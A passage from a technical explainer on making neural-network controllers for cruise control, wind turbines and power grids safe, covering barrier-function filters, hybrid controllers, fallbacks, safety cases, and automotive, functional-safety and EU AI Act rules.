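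A shield that waits until the last moment and then brakes fully is unpleasant for passengers and dangerous for the car behind. A barrier-function filter acts earlier and more gently. It applies the condition for a barrier certificate, described earlier, to each command. Mestres, Cortés and Sontag (2025), in *Universal Formulas for Safe Control and Their Neural Network Approximations*, give the general condition. In its simplest form, it is

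rate of change of h ≥ −γ·h,

where h is the barrier's value and γ is a positive constant that engineers choose. Among the commands that satisfy this, the filter picks the one closest to the network's command.

For cruise control, h can again be the spare distance:

h = gap − c²/(2B)

Here c is the closing speed and B the braking rate. The gap shrinks at the rate c, and the closing speed changes at the rate a, the car's acceleration. The spare distance therefore changes at the rate −c − (c/B)·a. Putting this into the condition gives

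−c − (c/B)·a ≥ −γ·h,

and solving for a, while the car is closing, gives the filter's limit:

a ≤ γ·B·h/c − B

Suppose the gap is 20 metres, the closing speed is 10 m/s, B is 3 m/s² and γ is 1 per second. The braking distance is 16.7 metres, so h is 3.3 metres. The limit on acceleration is 1 × 3 × 3.3/10 − 3 = −2 m/s². Because there is only one limit on one command, the filter applies whichever is lower, the limit or the network's command. If the network commands an acceleration of 1 m/s², the filter replaces it with braking at 2 m/s². If the network already brakes at 2.5 m/s², the filter changes nothing.

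At the same gap, the shield would still let the network accelerate, but would have to brake almost fully about a third of a second later. The constant γ determines how early the filter intervenes. With γ = 1, a car closing at 10 m/s may coast only while it has at least 10 metres to spare, compared with 1 metre in the earlier example, where γ = 10. If commands come every 0.1 seconds, γ should not exceed 10, or the car could use up its spare distance before the next command.

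The limit is never below −B as long as h is zero or more, so full braking always satisfies it. Other choices of h don't guarantee this. Suppose an engineer uses the time-gap margin, d − 10 − 1.4·v, where d is the gap and v the car's speed. The same steps give

a ≤ (γ·h − c)/1.4.

For a car with 5 metres of margin that is closing at 10 m/s, the limit with γ = 1 is −3.6 m/s². The car can brake at only 3 m/s², so no available command satisfies the condition. This is the car from the section on adaptive cruise control that still meets the time-gap rule but can no longer avoid breaking it. Engineers therefore have to show that a filter always has an available command before they rely on it.

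Another difficulty arises when a machine's command affects h only after a delay. For such machines, *Neural Barriers* (Pan, Catellani and colleagues, 2026) uses a higher-order version of the condition, which also limits how fast h's rate of change may itself change. In a wind turbine, generator torque acts directly on the rotor's acceleration, so the simple condition works for a torque filter. A pitch command first has to turn the blades through a lagging actuator, and in the GE model it appears only in the third derivative of rotor speed, so a pitch filter needs a third-order condition. Unfortunately, pitch is also the command that can stop a strong gust from overspeeding the rotor.

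The guarantee also depends on the model's accuracy. A 10 percent downhill slope reduces the car's braking deceleration by about 1 m/s², which increases the braking distance from a closing speed of 10 m/s from 16.7 to about 25 metres. The car in the example, 20 metres behind, is therefore already in the losing set when the filter commands gentle braking. Engineers can avoid this by setting B to the weakest braking the car will ever have, but this makes the filter more cautious on level roads.

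Pan and colleagues instead estimate the model's error during operation. A small network learns the difference between the predicted and measured motion, and a form of conformal prediction bounds the remaining error. The filter allows for the worst error within that bound. They tested the method on a 38-gram quadrotor flying between obstacles in a wind of 7.6 m/s, with a new command 100 times a second. The guarantee holds only with a chosen probability and under assumptions about how smoothly the disturbance changes.

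Any of these mechanisms can fail if a sensor reading is wrong. If the radar measures a gap of 20 metres when the true gap is 15 metres, the filter commands braking at 2 m/s² even though a crash is already unavoidable. The monitor should therefore have its own sensor, or at least subtract the radar's largest expected error from the measured gap.

When there are many limits and commands, the filter has to solve a small optimisation problem at each step. Mestres and colleagues warn that this can take too long and that the resulting commands may change abruptly. They train a neural network to approximate a smoother formula, but the approximation may break the limits in some states. A further step can force the output back within the limits, but makes it somewhat less smooth. Engineers who use the version without that step to protect a neural-network controller would be relying on a second network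 that is also unproved.

### The 2022 hybrid controllers

Song and colleagues tested a less formal kind of combination in their benchmark. For four of the nine systems, including cruise control, they combined a classical controller with a learned one in three ways:

- Scenario-based switching uses whichever controller did better in earlier tests of the current kind of situation. For example, one controller may take over when the error is large and the other when it is small.
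- Averaging sends the machine the mean of the two commands.
- Random switching picks one of the two controllers by chance, every 0.1 seconds or every second.

They then searched for violations with the same four methods. The table shows in how many of 30 trials each method found a violation of the cruise-control distance requirement. The top row repeats the earlier result for the classical controller.

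| Cruise controller | Nelder–Mead | CMA-ES | Simulated annealing | SOAR | All 120 trials |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Classical alone | 3 | 16 | 2 | 0 | 21 |
| Scenario-based switching | 0 | 11 | 2 | 0 | 13 |
| Averaging | 4 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 6 |
| Random, every second | 3 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 5 |
| Random, every 0.1 seconds | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 2 |

Song and colleagues recommend scenario-based switching, writing in their summary that it outperformed the other two approaches in most cases. The table doesn't support this for cruise control. CMA-ES found violations in 11 of 30 trials of the scenario-based controller, and no search method found them in more than four trials of any other hybrid. The results for the chemical reactor are similar, with the searches finding violations in 25 of 120 trials for scenario-based switching, one for averaging and none for the faster random switching. Scenario-based switching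 did not have the fewest violations outright in any of the four systems.

The summary may be based on other measures, such as how closely the car kept to its speed limit, where the scenario-based controller did well. As with the earlier falsification results, the counts don't show which controllers are safer. I still wouldn't cite this experiment as evidence that switching by scenario makes a car safe.

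The good result for fast random switching makes sense because the car takes about half a second to respond to a command, so ten random choices a second have much the same effect as averaging the two controllers. With one choice a second, the wrong controller may stay in control for several seconds. In the fuel system, this led to failures of slow random switching in 59 of 120 trials, while the searches never made the other three hybrids fail.

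Averaging two controllers' commands can make the car brake too weakly. If the car needs to brake at 3 m/s² and one controller commands that while the other commands coasting, the average is only 1.5 m/s². An override would apply the full 3 m/s².

None of these hybrids is a simplex architecture, because no one proved that either controller could recover from the state in which it took over. In cruise control, the searches found failures in the classical controller more often than in any of the hybrids, so the classical controller would need such a proof before it could serve as the trusted controller.

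### What each machine can fall back on

The proofs in the earlier sections show that a car can avoid the one ahead by braking fully if it starts early enough, but they don't cover the car behind or what happens after the car has stopped in a motorway lane. A fallback that brakes only as hard as necessary and then follows at a safe distance is therefore better than an emergency stop. Handing control to the driver is too slow by itself, because a car closing at 10 m/s gets 20 metres closer if the driver takes 2 seconds to react.

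A wind turbine has the clearest fallback of the three systems, which is to feather the blades and stop. Its separate protection system already does this, whatever the network commands. The protection system has to act early because the rotor gains up to 0.9 rpm every second after losing the grid connection at rated power. If detecting the fault and turning the blades takes 1.5 seconds, the rotor may gain 1.35 rpm, so the system has to trigger below about 12.9 rpm to stay within the benchmark's limit of 14.3 rpm. That is only about 0.8 rpm above the normal speed of 12.1 rpm, so there is little room for ordinary gusts to speed up the rotor without triggering a stop.

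Because a stop strains the tower and wastes energy, a sensible design would use two stages. A monitor would first hand control of torque and pitch to the classical controller, and the protection system would stop the rotor only if that failed. Stopping can also disrupt the grid. If 100 turbines of 5 megawatts share the same faulty neural network and all stop in the same gust, the grid loses 500 megawatts at once.

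A grid has no safe state equivalent to a parked car or a stopped rotor. As the Iberian blackout showed, a plant that disconnects to protect itself can raise the voltage for the plants still connected. An inverter's fallback should therefore normally keep the inverter connected and use a fixed control law that makes it absorb more reactive power as the voltage rises. That law must also be stable when every inverter uses it at once, since a fault in shared software could trigger all the fallbacks together. The earlier limit on how steeply each inverter may respond therefore applies to the fallback too.

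For a battery that supports the frequency, the fallback is to supply power when the frequency is low and absorb it when it is high. This works only if the battery is neither empty nor full. Suppose a battery can supply 10 percent of a microgrid's power for an hour, and the fallback may have to supply or absorb 5 percent for 15 minutes. Either task uses an eighth of the battery's capacity, so the monitor has to keep the charge between 12.5 and 87.5 percent. A neural network that sells the last of the charge during the evening peak may keep the frequency well within its limits and still leave the grid without a fallback if a generator trips an hour later.

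## Assembling the evidence into a safety case

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. Britain required offshore oil operators by law to produce safety cases after explosions and fire on the Piper Alpha platform killed 167 people in 1988. Operators could no longer just show that they had followed the rules, and each had to explain in writing why its own platform was safe.

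### How it differs from a test report, a proof or a certificate

A test report records what happened in particular runs, such as 1,000 drives without a crash. A proof shows that something cannot happen in a system described by a set of equations. A certificate of conformity is a declaration by a manufacturer or an inspection body that a product meets a named standard. A cruise control system can meet ISO 15622 and still hit a stationary car, because the standard doesn't require it to react to one.

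A safety case may use all of these as evidence. It also gives the reasons they are enough for the stated use and lists the assumptions behind them. The law firm Sidley's briefing *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) contrasts this approach with a rule that sets one performance figure for every vehicle.

The usual weakness of safety cases is that their writers want to find the system safe. In 2006, a Royal Air Force Nimrod caught fire over Afghanistan, and all 14 people on board died. The aircraft had a safety case, but Charles Haddon-Cave's official review found in 2009 that the writers had assumed from the start that it was safe, and had missed the danger. An independent reviewer should therefore ask what evidence would show each claim to be false, and whether anyone has looked for it.

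### A small case for a neural cruise controller

The top claim might be: "On motorways, at up to 30 m/s and with an attentive driver, the controller never causes the car to hit the vehicle ahead, as long as that vehicle brakes at no more than 7 m/s²." Nobody could support this claim without those conditions. The claim rests on five sub-claims.

| Sub-claim | Evidence | Can a proof about the network establish it? |
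|---|---|---|
| The requirements cover every way the controller could cause such a crash | hazard analysis, crash records, independent review | no |
| The network meets the requirements in the model | proof against a control envelope, falsification | yes |
| The model matches the car | braking tests with heavy loads, worn brakes, wet roads and slopes | no |
| The sensors are accurate enough | comparison with reference instruments, in bad weather and after ageing | no |
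| The fallback works | a separate proof about the fallback, tests with deliberate faults | no |

Most research in this field supports the second sub-claim. A proof about the network can't support the last one, because the fallback has to work when the network is wrong.

The requirements are hard to get right partly because several professions have to agree on them. In *Towards Safe and Robust Neural Network Controllers at CERN*, Fink, Adiego and colleagues describe a workflow that recent standards recommend. A safety engineer identifies what must not happen, a control engineer turns that into limits on measurable quantities, and a formal-methods expert writes the limits as formulas. The team usually has to repeat these steps several times. Control engineers think in terms of convergence and stability, formal-methods experts think in terms of logic, and they often misunderstand each other.

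The sub-claims also share the same spare distance. With the braking rates and reaction time in UN Regulation 157, two cars at 30 m/s need a gap of 33.2 metres. The research model's rule keeps them 52 metres apart, which leaves 18.8 metres to spare. Suppose three teams each find a problem:

- Worn brakes deliver 5 m/s² instead of 6, which takes 15 metres.
- The brakes respond 0.1 seconds later than expected, which takes 3 metres.
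- The radar overstates the gap by 1 metre.

Each team could truthfully report that its own problem fits within the margin, but together the problems take up 19 metres, which leaves the car too little room. Someone has to add up these distances, and the safety case is the natural place to do it.

### The assumptions behind a proof

| Assumption | How it can fail | How engineers check it |
|---|---|---|
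| The plant equations are right | the brakes are weaker or the road is steeper | measure stopping distances, and compare predicted with measured motion |
| The sensors are accurate | the radar overstates the gap | compare readings with a reference instrument |
| Commands arrive on time | a busy processor delays one | bound the worst-case running time, and measure the delay from radar to brakes |
| Rounding doesn't matter | the car's processor rounds numbers that the proof treats as exact | verify the rounded network, or allow for the largest rounding error |
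| The weights never change | an update or a memory fault alters them | compare checksums, and repeat the proof after retraining |

Engineers need to check the plant equations against tests on several cars from the production line, including old ones, and not just one prototype. This is because Ullrich and colleagues expect any physical system to differ slightly between training and deployment, owing to sensor noise, production tolerances and recalibration. UNECE's *UN Regulation No 171* (2024), which covers driver assistance, similarly defines a sensor's detection range as the distance at which the system still recognises an object reliably after a lifetime of wear.

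Rounding is usually harmless if the car stores numbers in the common 32-bit format, which keeps about seven significant digits, but it can still invalidate a proof that has almost no margin. For example, adding 1 to 100,000,000 in that format and then subtracting 100,000,000 gives 0 instead of 1.

Compressing the network is riskier. To save memory, a manufacturer may store each weight as one of 256 values. If the weights lie between −1 and 1, this rounding changes each weight by up to 0.004. In a unit with 20 inputs, each as large as 10, the weighted sum could be wrong by up to 0.8. The proof should therefore cover the compressed network that goes into the car.

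A memory fault can do far more damage, because one flipped bit in the 32-bit format can turn a weight of 0.5 into about 1.7 × 10³⁸. A checksum at start-up would miss a bit that flips during the drive, so the car needs error-correcting memory or repeated checks. For deliberate changes, Regulation 171 provides for a software identification number, which authorities can use to check whether a car is running the approved version.

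### What the car standards ask

ISO 26262 (second edition, 2018) deals with harm from faults in a car's electronics and software. Engineers rate each hazard by how severe the harm would be, how often the situation arises and how easily the driver could control it. These ratings determine one of four levels, A to D, with D requiring the most rigorous development. The standard also requires a safety case.

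ISO 21448, published in 2022, covers harm that occurs when nothing has broken but the design or the sensors can't cope with the situation. An example is a network that computes exactly what its weights specify but still brakes too late. Engineers sort driving situations by whether they are hazardous and whether they are known, then try to reduce the number of unknown hazardous ones. ISO standards are voluntary, although laws and supply contracts can make them compulsory in practice, so Yusuf and Gaaloul slightly overstate the requirement when they write that automotive systems must comply with ISO 21448.

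Neither standard was written mainly for neural networks. ISO/PAS 8800, *Road vehicles — Safety and artificial intelligence* (2024), fills part of that gap. It covers machine learning in production vehicles and describes properties that engineers can use to argue that no unreasonable risk remains. It has chapters on architecture and data but doesn't cover deep neural networks in detail. It is a publicly available specification, which is less settled than a full international standard, and ISO already lists it for revision. Engineers can use it to plan a safety case, but shouldn't expect it to give pass/fail criteria for a particular network.

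### General standards, turbines and grids

For other industries, the main document is ISO/IEC TR 5469, *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems* (2024). It covers AI inside a safety function, conventional safety functions that guard AI-controlled equipment, and AI used to design safety functions. It is a technical report, so it offers guidance and sets no requirements.

Its successor, TS 22440, will set requirements. Engineers are meant to use it alongside existing functional safety standards, according to *Artificial intelligence*, a project page from the German standards body DIN. BSI, the British standards body, describes the same scope as before, and the text also considers how security threats can affect safety. The part with worked examples, ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems — Part 3*, was still a committee draft when its comment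 period closed in April 2026.

No wind-turbine or grid standard seems to have specific rules for learned controllers. The turbine design standard and the European grid codes mostly regulate what the machine does, regardless of what computes its commands. A manufacturer can therefore use a neural network if the turbine's loads and grid behaviour stay within limits, but gets no guidance on what evidence would be convincing. Similarly, Fink and colleagues report that IEC 61511, the process industry's standard for automatic safety systems, doesn't cover neural networks.

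### The EU AI Act

The AI Act treats an AI system as high-risk if its provider intends it as a safety component in the management and operation of electricity supply. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) changed the definition of a safety component with effect from 27 July 2026. The term now covers a component whose purpose is to prevent or reduce risks to people or property, and one whose failure endangers them. Systems used only for non-safety aspects of tasks such as performance optimisation or automation don't count, unless their failure would endanger health and safety.

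The exemption may not apply to a network that schedules a battery's energy purchases and sales if its failure could empty the battery and leave a hospital's microgrid without backup, even though the scheduling looks like optimisation.

The draft examples in the European Commission's *Critical Infrastructure* help only a little, because none is a controller that acts on the grid by itself. The Commission counts a system as high-risk if it detects anomalies in grid data to support decisions about stability or shutdown. It exempts another anomaly detector whose findings a human operator checks, although the two differ little. It also exempts a tool that forecasts grid imbalances because the link to harm is indirect, even though bad forecasts could affect stability. The European Commission's *Draft Guidelines on the classification on highrisk AI general principles* (2026) state that the guidelines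 are not binding and that only the EU's Court of Justice can settle what the Act means.

The three machines come under different rules:

| Machine | How the AI requirements reach it | From when |
|---|---|---|
| Safety components in electricity supply | directly, through the AI Act | 2 December 2027 |
| Wind turbines | through machinery law, to which the Commission must add AI requirements | by 2 August 2028 |
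| Cars | through future vehicle rules, which must take the AI Act's requirements into account | no fixed date |

For turbines, the added requirements will cover only AI that the Act classes as high-risk, typically because it performs a safety function. A torque network backed by a separate protection system may fall outside them. For cars, the link is Article 109, which Prighter's *Chapter 13 (Art. 102 — 113) — Final provisions* reproduces.

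The duties include risk management, data quality, technical documentation, record-keeping, human oversight and robustness. A person can't approve ten commands a second, so oversight of a grid controller has to mean monitoring it and being able to switch to the fallback. In electricity supply, the provider assesses its own compliance, without review by an outside body.

Systems on the market before the duties begin are exempt until their design changes significantly, although those intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030. The amendment does not specify whether retraining counts as a significant change. A cautious operator would assume it can, because retraining may alter the network's command in every state.

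### UN and US rules for driver assistance

UN Regulation 171 covers systems that assist with steering and speed together, so it doesn't apply to cruise control alone. The driver stays responsible throughout. Approval depends on an audit of the manufacturer's documents, tests on tracks and public roads, and monitoring of cars in service. An annex explains how authorities should judge whether a manufacturer's simulations are credible, which is the question the third sub-claim above addresses.

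The regulation words its requirements in three ways. "Shall" means the requirement always applies. "Shall aim to" allows for circumstances when the system can't comply, much like the soft requirements in the 2022 benchmark. "Shall be designed to" is for requirements that authorities can check more easily from the design, for example by analysing the control strategy, which suits a PID controller better than a neural network.

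It also defines a collision risk as imminent when braking at less than 5 m/s² can't prevent the crash. The car in the research model can brake at no more than 3 m/s², so it is already in its losing set by the time the risk counts as imminent.

A proposal to amend Regulation 171 went to a vote in June 2026. According to session reports on GlobalAutoRegs, a website that tracks vehicle rules, Norway's representative worried that more hands-off driving and more manoeuvres started by the system would bring driver assistance too close to automated driving.

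The UN has stricter rules for cars that drive themselves. On 24 June 2026, its vehicle forum adopted the first global regulation for fully driverless systems, as Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles* (2026) reports. Manufacturers must present a safety case and run a safety management system. These rules don't cover a cruise controller that assists a driver, but they are likely to become the model for a convincing automotive safety case.

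In the United States, manufacturers certify their own cars to federal standards, none of which sets a following distance for adaptive cruise control. NHTSA acts mainly after the fact, by investigating defects and seeking recalls. Its *Standing General Order on Crash Reporting* requires named companies to report a crash if a system that controls both steering and speed was on within 30 seconds of it, and if someone died or went to hospital, an airbag opened, or the car hit a pedestrian or other vulnerable road user. The order doesn't require them to report crashes in which only cruise control was on.

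These reports can reveal hazards that a safety case has missed, but they can't show how often a system fails. Some manufacturers receive crash data from their cars automatically, while others learn of a crash only if the owner tells them. Companies also don't have to report how far their cars have driven. A company with more reported crashes may just have more cars or better data.

### Can a network meet standards written for ordinary software?

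Critics argue that the way ISO 26262 treats software does not suit neural networks. The standard expects engineers to trace each safety requirement to the code that implements it, colleagues to review that code, and tests to execute every part of it. A network's behaviour depends on its weights, so no line of code implements a requirement such as "brake when the gap is short". Test coverage also means little, because the program that runs a network of tanh units does the same arithmetic for every input, so a single test executes every line.

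Yusuf and Gaaloul add that learned controllers make the overall design more complicated. Their Simulink models with learned controllers had on average 25.7 percent more core blocks and 20.5 percent more connections than the classical versions. These counts are weak evidence about certification because they leave out the network's weights, which people cannot interpret.

Supporters reply that a trained network with fixed weights is an ordinary program that gives the same output for the same input. A verifier can check it over a whole range of inputs, which goes further than the coverage tests that engineers accept for hand-written code. Engineers may also use methods that ISO 26262 doesn't list if they justify them. Fink and colleagues note that the newer AI standards recommend formal verification for high-risk systems.

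Both sides agree that testing alone is not enough. At its strictest level, ISO 26262 aims for less than one dangerous random hardware failure in 100 million hours. To show with 95 percent confidence that a network meets the same rate, engineers would need 300 million hours of driving without a failure, or about 34,000 years. Supporters can fairly point out that the standard sets no such rate for hand-written software either, and relies on a disciplined development process.

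Which side is right depends mostly on whether engineers can write the requirement in terms of the network's inputs. They can if the inputs are the gap and the relative speeds, and a proof is then feasible for a small network. If the inputs are camera images, nobody has a formula for which pixels mean "a car 40 metres ahead". Fink and colleagues report that tools can handle image networks with tens of thousands of units, but most of these tools check only small changes around one chosen input. The supporters therefore have the better argument for a small cruise controller, while the critics have the better argument for a network that turns images into braking.

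### Does limiting the network's authority avoid the question?

Some engineers prefer to limit the network's authority rather than certify it. They either cap its effect on the command or add a conventional monitor and fallback, as in the simplex architecture. TR 5469 lists this arrangement as one of its three uses of AI.

A cap on the network's output makes the analysis much easier. Suppose a classical controller follows the law that Shang and Wang took from commercial cars, and a network may adjust the car's acceleration by at most 0.5 m/s². If the network always adds the full 0.5 m/s², the car settles 0.5/0.053 = 9.4 metres closer to the car ahead than intended. Engineers can design for that error without knowing the network's weights. They would still have to check hard braking, when the cap could reduce the car's deceleration.

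Limiting the network's authority may also help legally. The Commission's draft exempts a grid demand forecaster because other systems handle the core safety functions, and a gas-pipeline tool because existing safety systems keep working independently. By that reasoning, good evidence that the fallback works also helps show that the network is not a safety component.

But much of the burden of proof then shifts to the monitor, which needs a correct formula and reliable sensors of its own. Ullrich and colleagues also point out that these methods transfer easily between applications but limit what the AI can do. With a cap of 0.5 m/s², a network can smooth the ride, but it can't brake earlier and harder than the classical controller in an emergency, and that ability might be the best reason to install it.

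Limiting each device on a grid doesn't ensure that their combined effect is safe. If 1,000 batteries run the same network and each is allowed to shift its output by 1 megawatt, a shared fault can shift 1,000 megawatts at once, a third of the largest sudden loss that operators in Continental Europe plan for. A safety case for one battery would not cover this risk, so the grid operator needs one for the whole fleet.
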